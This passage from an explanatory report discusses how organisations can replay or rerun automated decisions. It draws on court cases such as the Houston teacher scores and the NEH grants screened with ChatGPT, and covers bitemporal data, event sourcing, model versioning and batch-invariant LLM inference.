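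The court relied on *Banks*, a 1982 appeal about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the appeal court overturned the dismissals. A general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to test the particular result. The Houston court thought the same held for teachers and their scores. This comes about as close as any of these cases to a duty to keep the materials needed to rerun a decision. The duty is narrow, though, because it rests on the constitutional protection of public employees, and the court decided only that the claim could go forward.

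The court also did not think that SAS had to open its code. In its view, if secret algorithms were incompatible with a fair process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and keep the algorithms secret. The parties reached a similar result when they settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

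The union had identified 12 members with permanent contracts whom the district had moved to dismiss between 2012 and 2014 over low scores. All of them had resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal hearing. The lawsuit sought a ban on using the scores, not damages, so winning it could not give those teachers their jobs back.

An organisation that uses a hosted model depends on its supplier in much the same way. SAS would have run the analysis again for a fee, but once a provider has retired a model snapshot, a customer may be unable to get a rerun at any price.

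### Grants screened with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit set up that year, had chosen which ones, looking for grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to find them.

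McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* documents the procedure unusually well. NEH staff had already sorted the grants by their connection to DEI. For each grant the staff had marked "not applicable," Fox pasted the short project description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither employee read the grant applications.

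ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, and for a project to digitise books with movable flaps. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the reasons came from ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, and the two employees refused.

The evidence available to the court grew a great deal over a year. The government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. It handed over about 3,700 more only after the court ordered a fuller search, and some of these described the use of ChatGPT. The judge could then read the prompt, the descriptions and the answers, which allowed playback. A replay would also have needed the model version and settings, but the judge's account of the screening gives neither and identifies the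 tool only as ChatGPT.

Nobody asked for a replay or for a rerun on better descriptions, and McMahon's reasoning explains why neither would have helped. The government argued that the court could not treat the grantees as one group, because it would have to examine whether each grant concerned DEI. McMahon answered that many labels were obviously wrong and that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because DOGE had cancelled grants for the views it associated with them and had no authority to do so. A corrected rerun helps only when the rule was acceptable and the fact was wrong, and here even a perfectly accurate classifier would have produced cancellations that were just as unlawful.

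A rerun might have answered one question in the case. McMahon suspected that Fox's repeated requests had steered ChatGPT towards finding reasons to cancel grants. Someone could have tested this by sending the same descriptions with a neutral question and comparing the answers. The result would not have changed the judgment, so neither side had much reason to try.

In May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations void, but the order did not require the government to pay out any grant money immediately. At the end of June the agency offered to reinstate the grants (Times Higher Education, *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle*, 2026). Grantees have to submit a form, answer any further questions and wait for a revised award notice before they can draw funds, according to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*.

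A new award notice can restore funding, but not the year that some scholars had already lost. The historian Benjamin Holtzman had agreed not to teach during his grant, which was supposed to run until August 2025, eight months before the ruling. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at another institution that depended on the NEH's money.

### Disputes that leave no public record

These four cases are public because organisations with resources pursued them: a union, a regulator, several scholarly associations, and colleges that needed correct figures to make their offers. If a person spots a wrong income figure and gets a grant after a phone call, there is no court opinion, and if they never spot the error, there is even less of a record. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often organisations decide on wrong facts, how often anyone asks them to recompute, or how often recomputing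 changes the answer.

The available figures are for wrong scores and indexes rather than changed outcomes. The 600,000 people in the Equifax order had wrong scores, and an unknown share of them got worse loans. The 200,000 student-aid records had a wrong index, which did not necessarily change the aid a student finally received. There is no count of wrong scores for Houston.

The use of AI can also stay hidden. In the humanities case, a 2025 preliminary ruling went largely against the government on a record with no detailed information about ChatGPT. If the parties had settled then, the case might have been remembered as an ordinary grant dispute. Other disputes may well have ended that way.

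It is also the only one of the four cases that involved a language model, and the main fault in that case was in the rule. No organisation in any of the four corrected a fact and reran a language model to see what the decision would have been.

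## Storing data, rules and models so a decision can be run again

The housing office can rerun the rent half of its March decision exactly. The same is true of most decisions that come from written rules or from a conventional machine-learning model, a formula fitted by computer to past cases. Prisons in Catalonia have used one such model, RisCanvi, since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, which multiplies each of 43 facts about the prisoner by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Anyone who has the weights, the cut-offs between risk levels and the 43 facts can redo the rating years later. In practice the facts are the hardest to recover, because most databases keep only the latest values.

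### Two dates for every fact

When a clerk replaces 2,900 with 2,090 in an ordinary database table, the change erases the figure behind the March decision. Keeping the old value with one date helps only partly, because rerunning the decision requires knowing both when a fact was true and when the office entered it. In *Temporal Patterns* (2005), the software writer Martin Fowler calls these actual time and record time. Database specialists call a table that holds both dates bitemporal.

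Suppose a clerk noticed the swapped digits during a routine check and corrected them on 20 November, two weeks before the appeal arrived. The applicant's rent had also risen to 1,200 euros on 1 June. A bitemporal table adds a row for each change and deletes nothing.

| Entry | Fact | Value in euros | True from | Entered on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | 2,900 | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 |
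| 2 | Rent | 1,045 | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 |
| 3 | Rent | 1,200 | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| 4 | Income | 2,090 | 1 January 2026 | 20 November 2026 |

Every query names two dates: *t*, the day the question is about, and *k*, the day whose knowledge the office wants to use. The program ignores entries made after *k* and entries that became true only after *t*, then takes the latest remaining entry for each fact. That gives these ratios of rent to income:

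- ratio(*t* = 3 March, *k* = 3 March) = 1,045 / 2,900 = 0.36, which the replay needs.
- ratio(*t* = 3 March, *k* = 4 December) = 1,045 / 2,090 = 0.50, which the corrected rerun needs.
- ratio(*t* = 4 December, *k* = 4 December) = 1,200 / 2,090 = 0.57, which is wrong for March.

A program that reads the current values gets 0.57, because it combines the corrected income with a rent the applicant did not start paying until June. Nobody would notice the error here, since 0.50 and 0.57 both pass the threshold of 0.40. But an applicant with a true March ratio of 0.38 and the same percentage rise in rent would get 0.44 and wrongly pass.

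Taking the latest entry assumes that each value holds until further notice. If the applicant's income had also changed in August, entry 4 would override that change, so each entry in a real table also needs an end date. The MariaDB database has built-in tables with such dates. The developers of PostgreSQL, another database, had planned a command for changing part of a period, but withdrew it on 15 September 2026, late in the testing of version 19. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces a fault in the command. Two users changed different years of the same contract at the same moment, and the second change vanished without an error message. In the housing office, if one clerk corrected the income for January to March while another corrected it for August, the August correction would never reach the table. A program can prevent this by locking the rows first, but its programmer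 has to remember to do so.

Fowler says that storing a detailed trace of a calculation when the program makes it is often a better way to explain a past bill than using bitemporal tables. For the housing office, a trace would be one line with the rent, the income, the ratio, the threshold and the result. That is enough for playback and a replay of the arithmetic. The corrected rerun also needs the right income for March, so the office must at least know when each value was true. For a small office, a trace plus that history is probably enough.

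### Which corrections to apply

The query for 3 March as known on 4 December returns every correction made since March, whether or not the applicant complained about the error. Suppose the office had also learned in October that 230 euros of the March rent paid for a parking space, which the grant rules exclude, so only 815 euros of rent counts. Correcting only the income gives a rent-to-income ratio of 0.50 and a pass, but correcting both figures gives 815 / 2,090 = 0.39 and a refusal.

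If the applicant wants to know whether the swapped digits caused the refusal on rent, the office should take the data as known on 3 March and replace only the income. The result shows that they did. If the office has to establish whether the grant was due, it needs to apply every correction, and the result shows that the grant was not due. Reporting only one of these results can easily mislead, so it is better to run both.

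An office that reruns decisions also needs a policy for people who complain about one error but end up worse off because the rerun corrects another. The US Department of Education faced this when it reran all its student-aid records, and it let colleges keep the original result if it was better for the student. An office that decides case by case will find it hard to defend treating people differently.

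A late entry may correct a mistake or record a backdated change. In Fowler's payroll example, a company pays an employee 100 dollars a day in its 25 February payroll, then learns on 15 March that the rate was 211 dollars from 15 February. If the employer agreed the raise only in March and backdated it, the February payroll was correct when it ran. A bitemporal table stores a backdated raise and a corrected typing error in the same way, with an entry date later than the true date. For a grant that depends on what the applicant had to live on in March, a raise agreed in September and backdated to March should probably not count. The table therefore needs another column giving the reason for each entry.

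### What a model read on the day

Machine-learning models often use inputs, called features, that a program calculates from many records. Suppose the office also used a small model to predict rent arrears, and one of its features was the number of late payments in the previous twelve months. The applicant paid late in April 2025, in September 2025, in February 2026 and on 1 March 2026. The landlord reported the last of these on 6 March.

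On 3 March the system counted three late payments. A program that calculates the feature in December for the previous twelve months finds two, because the 2025 payments have dropped out of the period. A program that sets the date back to 3 March but uses everything now on file finds four. To return the three that the model received, a query must set the date back to 3 March and use only the records on file that day.

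Engineers call a lookup of data as of a past date "point-in-time correct", and they developed it mainly for training models. According to *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026), it keeps later information out of the examples a model learns from. A feature store, a database that supplies features to models, usually offers such lookups. *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) describes a feature store as having two halves, one that holds the history for training and one that supplies current values to live models.

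Programmers get these lookups wrong in ways that are hard to see. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built a system that screens instant payments for money laundering and tested it on 1.56 million simulated payments. The property under test was that a feature for a payment at time *t* depends only on events before *t*:

*f*(*e*, *E*) = *f*(*e*, {*e′* ∈ *E* : time of *e′* < *t*})

Here *e* is the payment and *E* is the whole stream of events. The test replaces every event at or after *t* with different ones and checks that no earlier value changes. This test and a comparison of the program's historical and live versions uncovered three faults that code review had missed. One gave every new account a fictitious earlier payment, another mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments, and the third included events from the same millisecond as the payment under review.

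If the March program counted one payment too many, a replay has to make the same error. An office that has since repaired the program must keep the faulty version, or its replay will fail for a reason unrelated to the applicant's data.

### Copying the inputs or pointing to them

The safest way to preserve a model's inputs is to copy every value into the decision record when the model receives it. The copy matches what the model received even if the live database lagged behind or the feature program had a fault. For the housing office, the copy is a few dozen numbers and a letter.

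Copying long inputs takes a lot of resources. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where a recommendation model may read a user's last 100,000 actions. If every training example contains the full list, a user who opens the app ten times in a day leaves ten nearly identical copies. On one product, storing and moving this data would have taken more resources than the training itself.

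Meta's engineers replaced most of the copy with a reference. The system stores the values of recent actions, which may still be changing. For older actions, it stores only the start time, end time and length of the list, with an optional checksum. A program can later fetch that stretch of history and use the checksum, if there is one, to confirm that it matches the original.

The references work because nobody edits or deletes an old entry in this history. Guo and colleagues point out that the values of ordinary features may be overwritten. A reference to "the applicant's income" in an ordinary table would return 2,090 after 20 November, so a replay of the March decision would fail. References are therefore safe only for data in tables that never lose an entry, such as the bitemporal one above.

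### Replaying a log of events

A more thorough design stores every change as an event and derives everything else from the list of events. In *Event Sourcing* (2005), Fowler explains that a program can then rebuild the current state from scratch, reconstruct the state on any past date, or replace a wrong event and work out the consequences. Bookkeeping is a familiar example, since an account's balance is the sum of its entries.

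Dudycz, who writes about event-based software, gives an example from a hotel. An event recorded a total of 1,526.00 for a seven-night stay, made up of 1,260.00 for rooms, 168.00 for extras and 98.00 in city tax. The tax was wrong because the program charged all seven nights at the April rate of 14.00. Five nights were in March, at 9.00, so the tax should have been 45.00 + 28.00 = 73.00 and the total 1,501.00. The error is easy to repair because the event recorded the separate amounts, and an earlier event recorded the room rate and the price plan version. If the log had held only the total, nobody could have told which part was wrong.

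Fowler calls a correction inserted into the past a "retroactive event". *Retroactive Event* distinguishes the state the system is in now, the state it should have been in, and the state the organisation ends up with after repairs. For the housing case the steps would be:

1. The program finds the branch point, just before the office entered the income on 9 February.
2. It restores the state at that point, either from an earlier saved copy or by reversing later events one at a time.
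3. It marks the entry of 2,900 as rejected but leaves it in the log, and inserts an entry of 2,090 with the same true date.
4. It processes the later events again in order, each under the rule that applied on its date.
5. It compares the messages and payments that the two histories would have produced, and lists the differences for someone to put right.

During the fourth step the program must not send anything out, or the applicant will get a second set of letters. It must also not fetch new answers from outside. Fowler notes that if a decision used an exchange rate from 5 December, a replay on 20 December still needs the rate from the 5th, so the program should have saved it. Saving a language model's answer in the same way only lets the program repeat that answer, so this design can correct the rent half of the decision but not the hardship finding.

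The last step often needs a person. The program can show that the office should have sent an award letter in March, but it cannot undo a loan that the applicant took out in April because the grant was refused. Later decisions may also depend on earlier ones. In *eventual business consistency*, the programmer Kent Beck imagines a customer who says that last year's address change was wrong and that the move happened two years ago. Someone then has to undo two years of processing and redo it with the right address. If the system doesn't store both the date a change took effect and the date it was recorded, Beck writes, staff put the differences into an account called "Manual Corrections".

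If the program derives decisions again whenever it replays the log, the rebuilt history will contain an award on 3 March and no refusal, although the applicant has the refusal letter. *Eventsourcing Patterns* (2019) recommends storing each decision, right or wrong, as a separate event, so that the log still shows what the organisation decided. The organisation then adds the corrected result beside the original.

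Fowler had seen retroactive events used only rarely, mostly in accounting. They require a system that records every change as an event from the start, and adding this to an existing system is hard. Overeem, Spoor and colleagues (2021) name Netflix and Walmart's Jet.com among the companies that use event sourcing to make critical systems scalable and reliable. A housing office that handles a few appeals a month would get little for the effort of building such a system. It makes more sense for an organisation that regularly has to correct thousands of linked records.

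### Versions of rules and models

Rules, like facts, need to be stored with dates. If the office raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55 on 1 July, a program that contains only the number 0.55 can no longer rerun a March decision. Fowler's solution is to store rules in a table with dates and have the program look up the rule that applied on a given day.

Rules can also need a second date. Suppose the regulation had set the threshold at 0.35 since January and a programmer had typed 0.40 by mistake. The office would then have two thresholds for March, the 0.40 the program applied and the 0.35 it should have applied. Fowler warns that using two dates for rules gets very messy and should be a last resort. Most offices can serve the same purpose by keeping every old version of the program and a note of when each one ran.

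Models have their own threshold, which staff can change without changing the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that returns yes, no or "TBD", which sends the case to a person. During an audit, an organisation might raise the confidence required for a direct answer so that more cases go to people. The same model could then return yes for a case one week and refer the same case to a person the next. The system therefore stores the threshold used for each prediction, along with the model version, the probabilities and the final result.

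A model registry stores trained models, each with a version number and usually the code and data that produced it. The decision record should point to a version that nobody can change, since a name like "arrears-model" may refer to a different file by December. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running language models, advises recording fixed revisions and hashes of the artefacts. If the office stores the hash of its model file in March, it can confirm in December that the file in the registry is identical.

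Abolfadl's experiment shows why the hash has to come from the file that ran. The system scored payments by adding up the results of many small decision trees. Abolfadl converted this model to ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, and ran both versions on 303,129 test payments. The scores differed by only 0.000000074 on average, but 774 payments that had not triggered an alert now did, raising the number of alerts from 6,458 to 7,232.

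The cause was rounding. The original software added up the scores with 64-bit numbers, while the converted version used 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The threshold for an alert was only 0.000398, so tiny differences pushed many payments over it. If a bank had archived the original file but run the converted one, a replay would have given a different answer for about 1 payment in 400, even though the hash matched the registry. The record has to include the file format and the version of the software that ran it.

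### Finding every decision a bad record touched

To find everyone affected by an error like those in student aid or at Equifax, an organisation needs lineage, a record of the data used for each result. For the housing office this can be a table with two columns, the decision and an entry it used. The March refusal would have one row for entry 1 (income) and another for entry 2 (rent).

Suppose a faulty import on 9 February wrote 1,000 wrong incomes. A search for decisions that used any of those entries might return only 400, because the other 600 people had not applied for a grant. Without a table of the entries each decision used, the office would have to rerun every decision since 9 February, or search current incomes and risk missing decisions based on entries that a clerk has since corrected.

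Bad entries can also affect people whose own data were correct. This would have happened if the office had used the imported incomes to calculate a district average and its arrears model had compared applicants with that average. The search would then have to go from the bad entries to the average, and from there to every decision that used it. That is possible only if the program that calculated the average also recorded its inputs. For the Houston teachers' scores, such a search would have returned every score in the state, since each depended on a statewide average.

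### When the weights are gone

An organisation that has lost a model file can recover the same model by retraining if it has the exact data, code, settings and random seed, and the training is deterministic. If any of these conditions is not met, the retrained model may be as accurate as the original and still decide some cases differently. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that repeated runs of a deterministic learning method never disagree, whatever their accuracy.

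Churn is the share of cases on which an old and a new model disagree. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to it. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They disagree on 1% of cases if the second is wrong only where the first was, and on 10% + 9% = 19% if they never make the same mistake. For the 400 applications from the faulty import, that means between 4 and 76 changed decisions.

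These are limits, and real models may be far from the upper one. Singh and Castillo used data on about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to search for models of similar accuracy that also treated groups of prisoners comparably. These models agreed on individual prisoners substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. The models were simple scoring formulas with whole-number weights, so more flexible ones might disagree more.

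People near a threshold are the most exposed, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which members of minority groups were also disproportionately affected. Some training methods add to the problem. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) examines a technique that adds random noise during training to keep a model from revealing individuals' data. It measures how often two models trained with different seeds disagree about each person. An organisation that uses this technique to protect privacy has even more reason to archive the finished model.

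A retrained model can still provide evidence about a past decision. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that equally good models often disagree on most of the cases that change after an update. An office could therefore train several equally good models in March and record whether they agree on each applicant. If they all agreed on an applicant and the office later lost the original model file, a rerun on a retrained model would be fairly convincing. If they disagreed, the rerun would show little.

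When equally accurate models disagree about a prisoner's risk, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest estimate. A lender or housing office that has lost its original model could similarly use the most favourable answer from equally accurate models. This seems fair to the applicant when the organisation lost the model, but it does not recover what the old model would have decided.

### Keeping inputs and erasing people

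Everything described so far requires an organisation to keep personal data, including data it knows is wrong, such as the income of 2,900 euros. The entry accurately records what the office believed on 3 March, so keeping it seems compatible with a right to correction, as long as no new decision uses it. The limits on how long an organisation may store personal data are harder to satisfy.

One approach is to store less data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a separate policy for each field, so that an organisation can restrict access to some data, encrypt other data and permanently remove secrets. The housing office could keep the number of late payments and delete the bank statements it came from. The office could still replay the decision, but if the applicant later showed that one of the payments was on time, it could not recount the late payments without the statements.

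Another approach, crypto-shredding, suits logs from which nothing should be deleted. The program encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key and stores the keys elsewhere. When the appeal period ends, the office destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. arc42's *event sourcing*, part of a guide to software quality, recommends a drill to confirm that nobody can still recover the data from the log, saved copies of the system's state, or tables derived from the log. Derived tables are a weak point because they may contain an applicant's income in plain text.

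Replacing personal data with a hash does not erase it. If incomes are whole euros below 10,000, there are only 10,000 possible hashes, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Hashes are also used to detect tampering in logs. In Abolfadl's system, each log entry includes a code that depends on the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain at that point. Deleting someone's data would also break the chain, unless the code is computed from the encrypted text, which stays in the log after the key is deleted.

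None of these techniques lets the office rerun a decision on data that no longer exists. The office has to choose when to destroy the data, and any date has a drawback. If it destroys the keys after 12 months, it cannot rerun a decision when an error surfaces later, and can only make a fresh one on papers that the applicant supplies again.

### What organisations record in practice

Little seems to have been published on what organisations store about automated decisions. Singh and Castillo provide some evidence from Catalan prisons, where staff are supposed to evaluate every prisoner every six months. They found longer gaps for most prisoners, and complete records, with all 43 facts, were reliably available only near the end of a prison sentence. A prisoner contesting a rating from the middle of a sentence might find that some of the inputs were never recorded.

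*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that captures the full record. The closest is the decision log of OPA, a program that checks requests against written policies. It holds the input, the result and the policy version, but has no fields for details of a machine-learning model, the origin of its features or a person's decision to overrule the model. The paper proposes a single record for each decision that covers all of these.

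Researchers disagree about whether organisations should aim for a single record of each decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating complaints, so that outsiders can review the whole process as well as single decisions. They don't prescribe a format. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) objects that a reviewer then has to collect information from several places, and asks for one record, made when the organisation issues the decision, that a reader can understand without other documents. The single record is a much better starting point for a rerun because it shows which letter, income and threshold were used together. Records from the earlier stages matter when someone has to retrain a lost model.

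Record-keeping also changes how people work. In a study summarised in *Record Sufficiency*, most respondents who noticed a change after their organisations introduced records for accountability said it was positive. But some said that colleagues had changed the timing or content of entries, put events into favourable categories or falsified records. A database that sets the entry date itself prevents backdating, and a chained log reveals later changes. Neither stops an official from ticking a box to say they read a letter that they only glanced at.

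## Why identical input can give different outputs, and how serving software prevents it

Suppose the housing office had run an open-weight model on its own machine in March and stored the letter, the full prompt, the weights, the settings and the serving software (the program that receives requests and runs the model on them). In December it sends the same request again at temperature 0. The model returned "hardship not shown" in March but now returns "hardship shown", although the office has changed nothing. This can happen because computers round when they add, and serving software does not always add the same numbers in the same order.

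### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the size. If 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, a computer gives these results:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the stored number doesn't have enough digits to hold both 1e20 and 0.1, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The company's researchers also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

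Language models usually run on much coarser numbers than these. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can store 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1.0. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total.

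### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A model computes a score for every possible next token through a long series of such sums. Rounding rarely changes which token scores highest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the top token led the runner-up at 2.6 million positions in texts from three small open-weight models. At a typical position, the top token was more than 50 times as likely as the runner-up. At about 1% of positions, it was less than 11% more likely, so a small error could reverse their order.

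Yuan and colleagues show such a reversal in two runs of a model on the same request. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs had produced the same text up to that point, then continued with different words.

The difference then grows because the model computes each word from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, and then again under normal load. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs rarely matched again.

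Long answers are therefore more likely to change than short ones. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.001, that is about 1% for 10 tokens and 39% for 500. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often whole answers would differ, and the typical prediction was about 1.5 times the measured rate.

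If the office's model outputs its finding in the first few tokens, rounding can change the finding only if the top options were nearly tied. If the model first reasons for two pages, rounding can change a word in the second sentence, and the reasoning that follows can then lead to a different finding.

### How other people's requests change the sum

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small processors that work in parallel. To use these processors fully, serving software handles several requests together as a batch, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes.

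Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors, and each adds two numbers. If four requests run together, there is enough work for each processor to take whole sums, so it adds the four numbers one after another. With the numbers 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 and room for only three significant digits, the results are:

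- Alone: 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
- In a batch of four: 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does each later addition, so the total is 1,000.

The server never mixes different applicants' letters, but the number of letters on it can still affect the answer to each one. The office would not think to record how many other requests were running on 3 March.

Thinking Machines presents strong evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel threads finish in a random order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, but Thinking Machines researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. GPUs do have an instruction that adds numbers in order of arrival, but kernels for running language models rarely need it. If a server received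 exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same answers, but each customer sends only part of that set and cannot repeat the rest.

An experiment in *CertiSum* (2026), which presents a method for getting identical bits on different machines, supports the same conclusion. It ran 32 questions through an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on AMD chips with ordinary deterministic settings. Each question got the same answer every time it ran alone, but 3 of the 32 answers changed when the questions ran in batches of four. If random timing were the cause, some answers should have changed between the solo runs too.

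The timing explanation does hold for some software. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, lists one step that adds numbers in the order they arrive unless the user turns on a special mode. The step is part of LoRA, a way of adapting a model with a small set of extra weights. An office that has adapted its model this way could get different answers to identical requests even when it sends them one at a time.

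### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines tested the effect on a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000-token answers included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 then split again at later near-ties. With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

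Both birthplaces are correct, so this divergence would do little harm in a biography. But in a housing decision, the near-tie might be between "shown" and "not shown".

### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result in any batch. Zhao and colleagues write this as *K*ₙ(*X*)ᵢ = *K*ₘ(*X′*)ⱼ, where *K* is the kernel, *X* and *X′* are batches of *n* and *m* requests, and request *i* in *X* is the same as request *j* in *X′*. To make a whole model batch-invariant, engineers have to fix three operations that add up many numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalisation, which rescales values between layers.

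Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing. The usual software library holds many kernels for it and picks the fastest for the batch size. Thinking Machines uses a single kernel for all sizes, which wastes capacity on very small batches, where the fast kernels would split each sum among several processors.

Attention is harder to make consistent. It weighs all earlier tokens to compute the next one, so the sums run over the whole text so far. The server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and may read a long prompt in pieces. Suppose the kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, while handling all 128 together takes four. Thinking Machines writes the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always works through one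 continuous text.

Attention over a long text also needs several processors for each sum. The usual method divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the GPU busy, so 1,000 tokens may become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size. If that size is 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

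These changes slow the server down. In a test with 1,000 short answers on one GPU, the ordinary vLLM software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary software. Thinking Machines reports a speed loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication and says it made little effort to optimise. Gond and colleagues later measured a 63% loss at peak speed with the same kernels, on matrices the size of those in a Llama model.

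### The batch-invariant mode in vLLM

vLLM now includes this method as a mode that a user turns on with one setting. It also works at higher temperatures if the request carries a seed, so an office that used a temperature of 0.7 in March could still get the same text again. The mode is in beta, and vLLM supports it on these chips:

- NVIDIA GPUs with "compute capability" 8.0 or higher, the maker's measure of a chip's generation
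- three families of AMD Instinct GPUs
- Intel GPUs, with one particular attention kernel

vLLM also lists the models on which its developers have tested the mode, and says that others may work. Some models that run across several GPUs can still give varying results, though none of those on the list. An office that wants to replay decisions should check its model and chips before it makes the first decision.

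Suzuki tested the mode by turning it on and off and changing nothing else. Suzuki used 70 prompts, built from public documents about blood glucose meters, to ask the model whether a device met a requirement. Eight senders sent the prompts at the same time, five runs each, to one vLLM server running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

With the mode off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", varied on 5. With the mode on, no output varied, and all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run that sent one request at a time. The mode lengthened the run from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes, or 18%. A second model, Qwen3-32B, behaved the same way. A third, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run in the mode, and without it the label varied on 12 of 70 prompts.

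If findings on the housing office's letters varied as often as Gemma's outputs did, about 29 of the 400 letters from the faulty import would get a different finding at least once in five runs, even if nobody corrected an income.

Suzuki works for GFLOPS, which sells the document assessment pipeline the study tested, and is the inventor on a patent application for it. The company gains if customers believe that exact reproduction is possible and cheap. Suzuki also added this test while the study was under way. But the mode is part of vLLM, the models are public, and anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat the comparison. The result also agrees with the Thinking Machines experiment.

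### Variation that batch invariance does not remove

Batch size is only one of the things that change on a busy server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the full guarantee a server would have to make. It holds fixed the model weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the numbers. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling must then produce bit-for-bit identical scores and the same tokens at every position both runs reach.

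They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, against this definition. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed in every category. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the scores matched exactly. Both modes used the same type of attention kernel here, and a different type also failed in every category.

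| Server running Gemma 3 4B | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces or whole | Text generated token by token or read at once | Opening of the prompt from cache or computed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, ordinary mode | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
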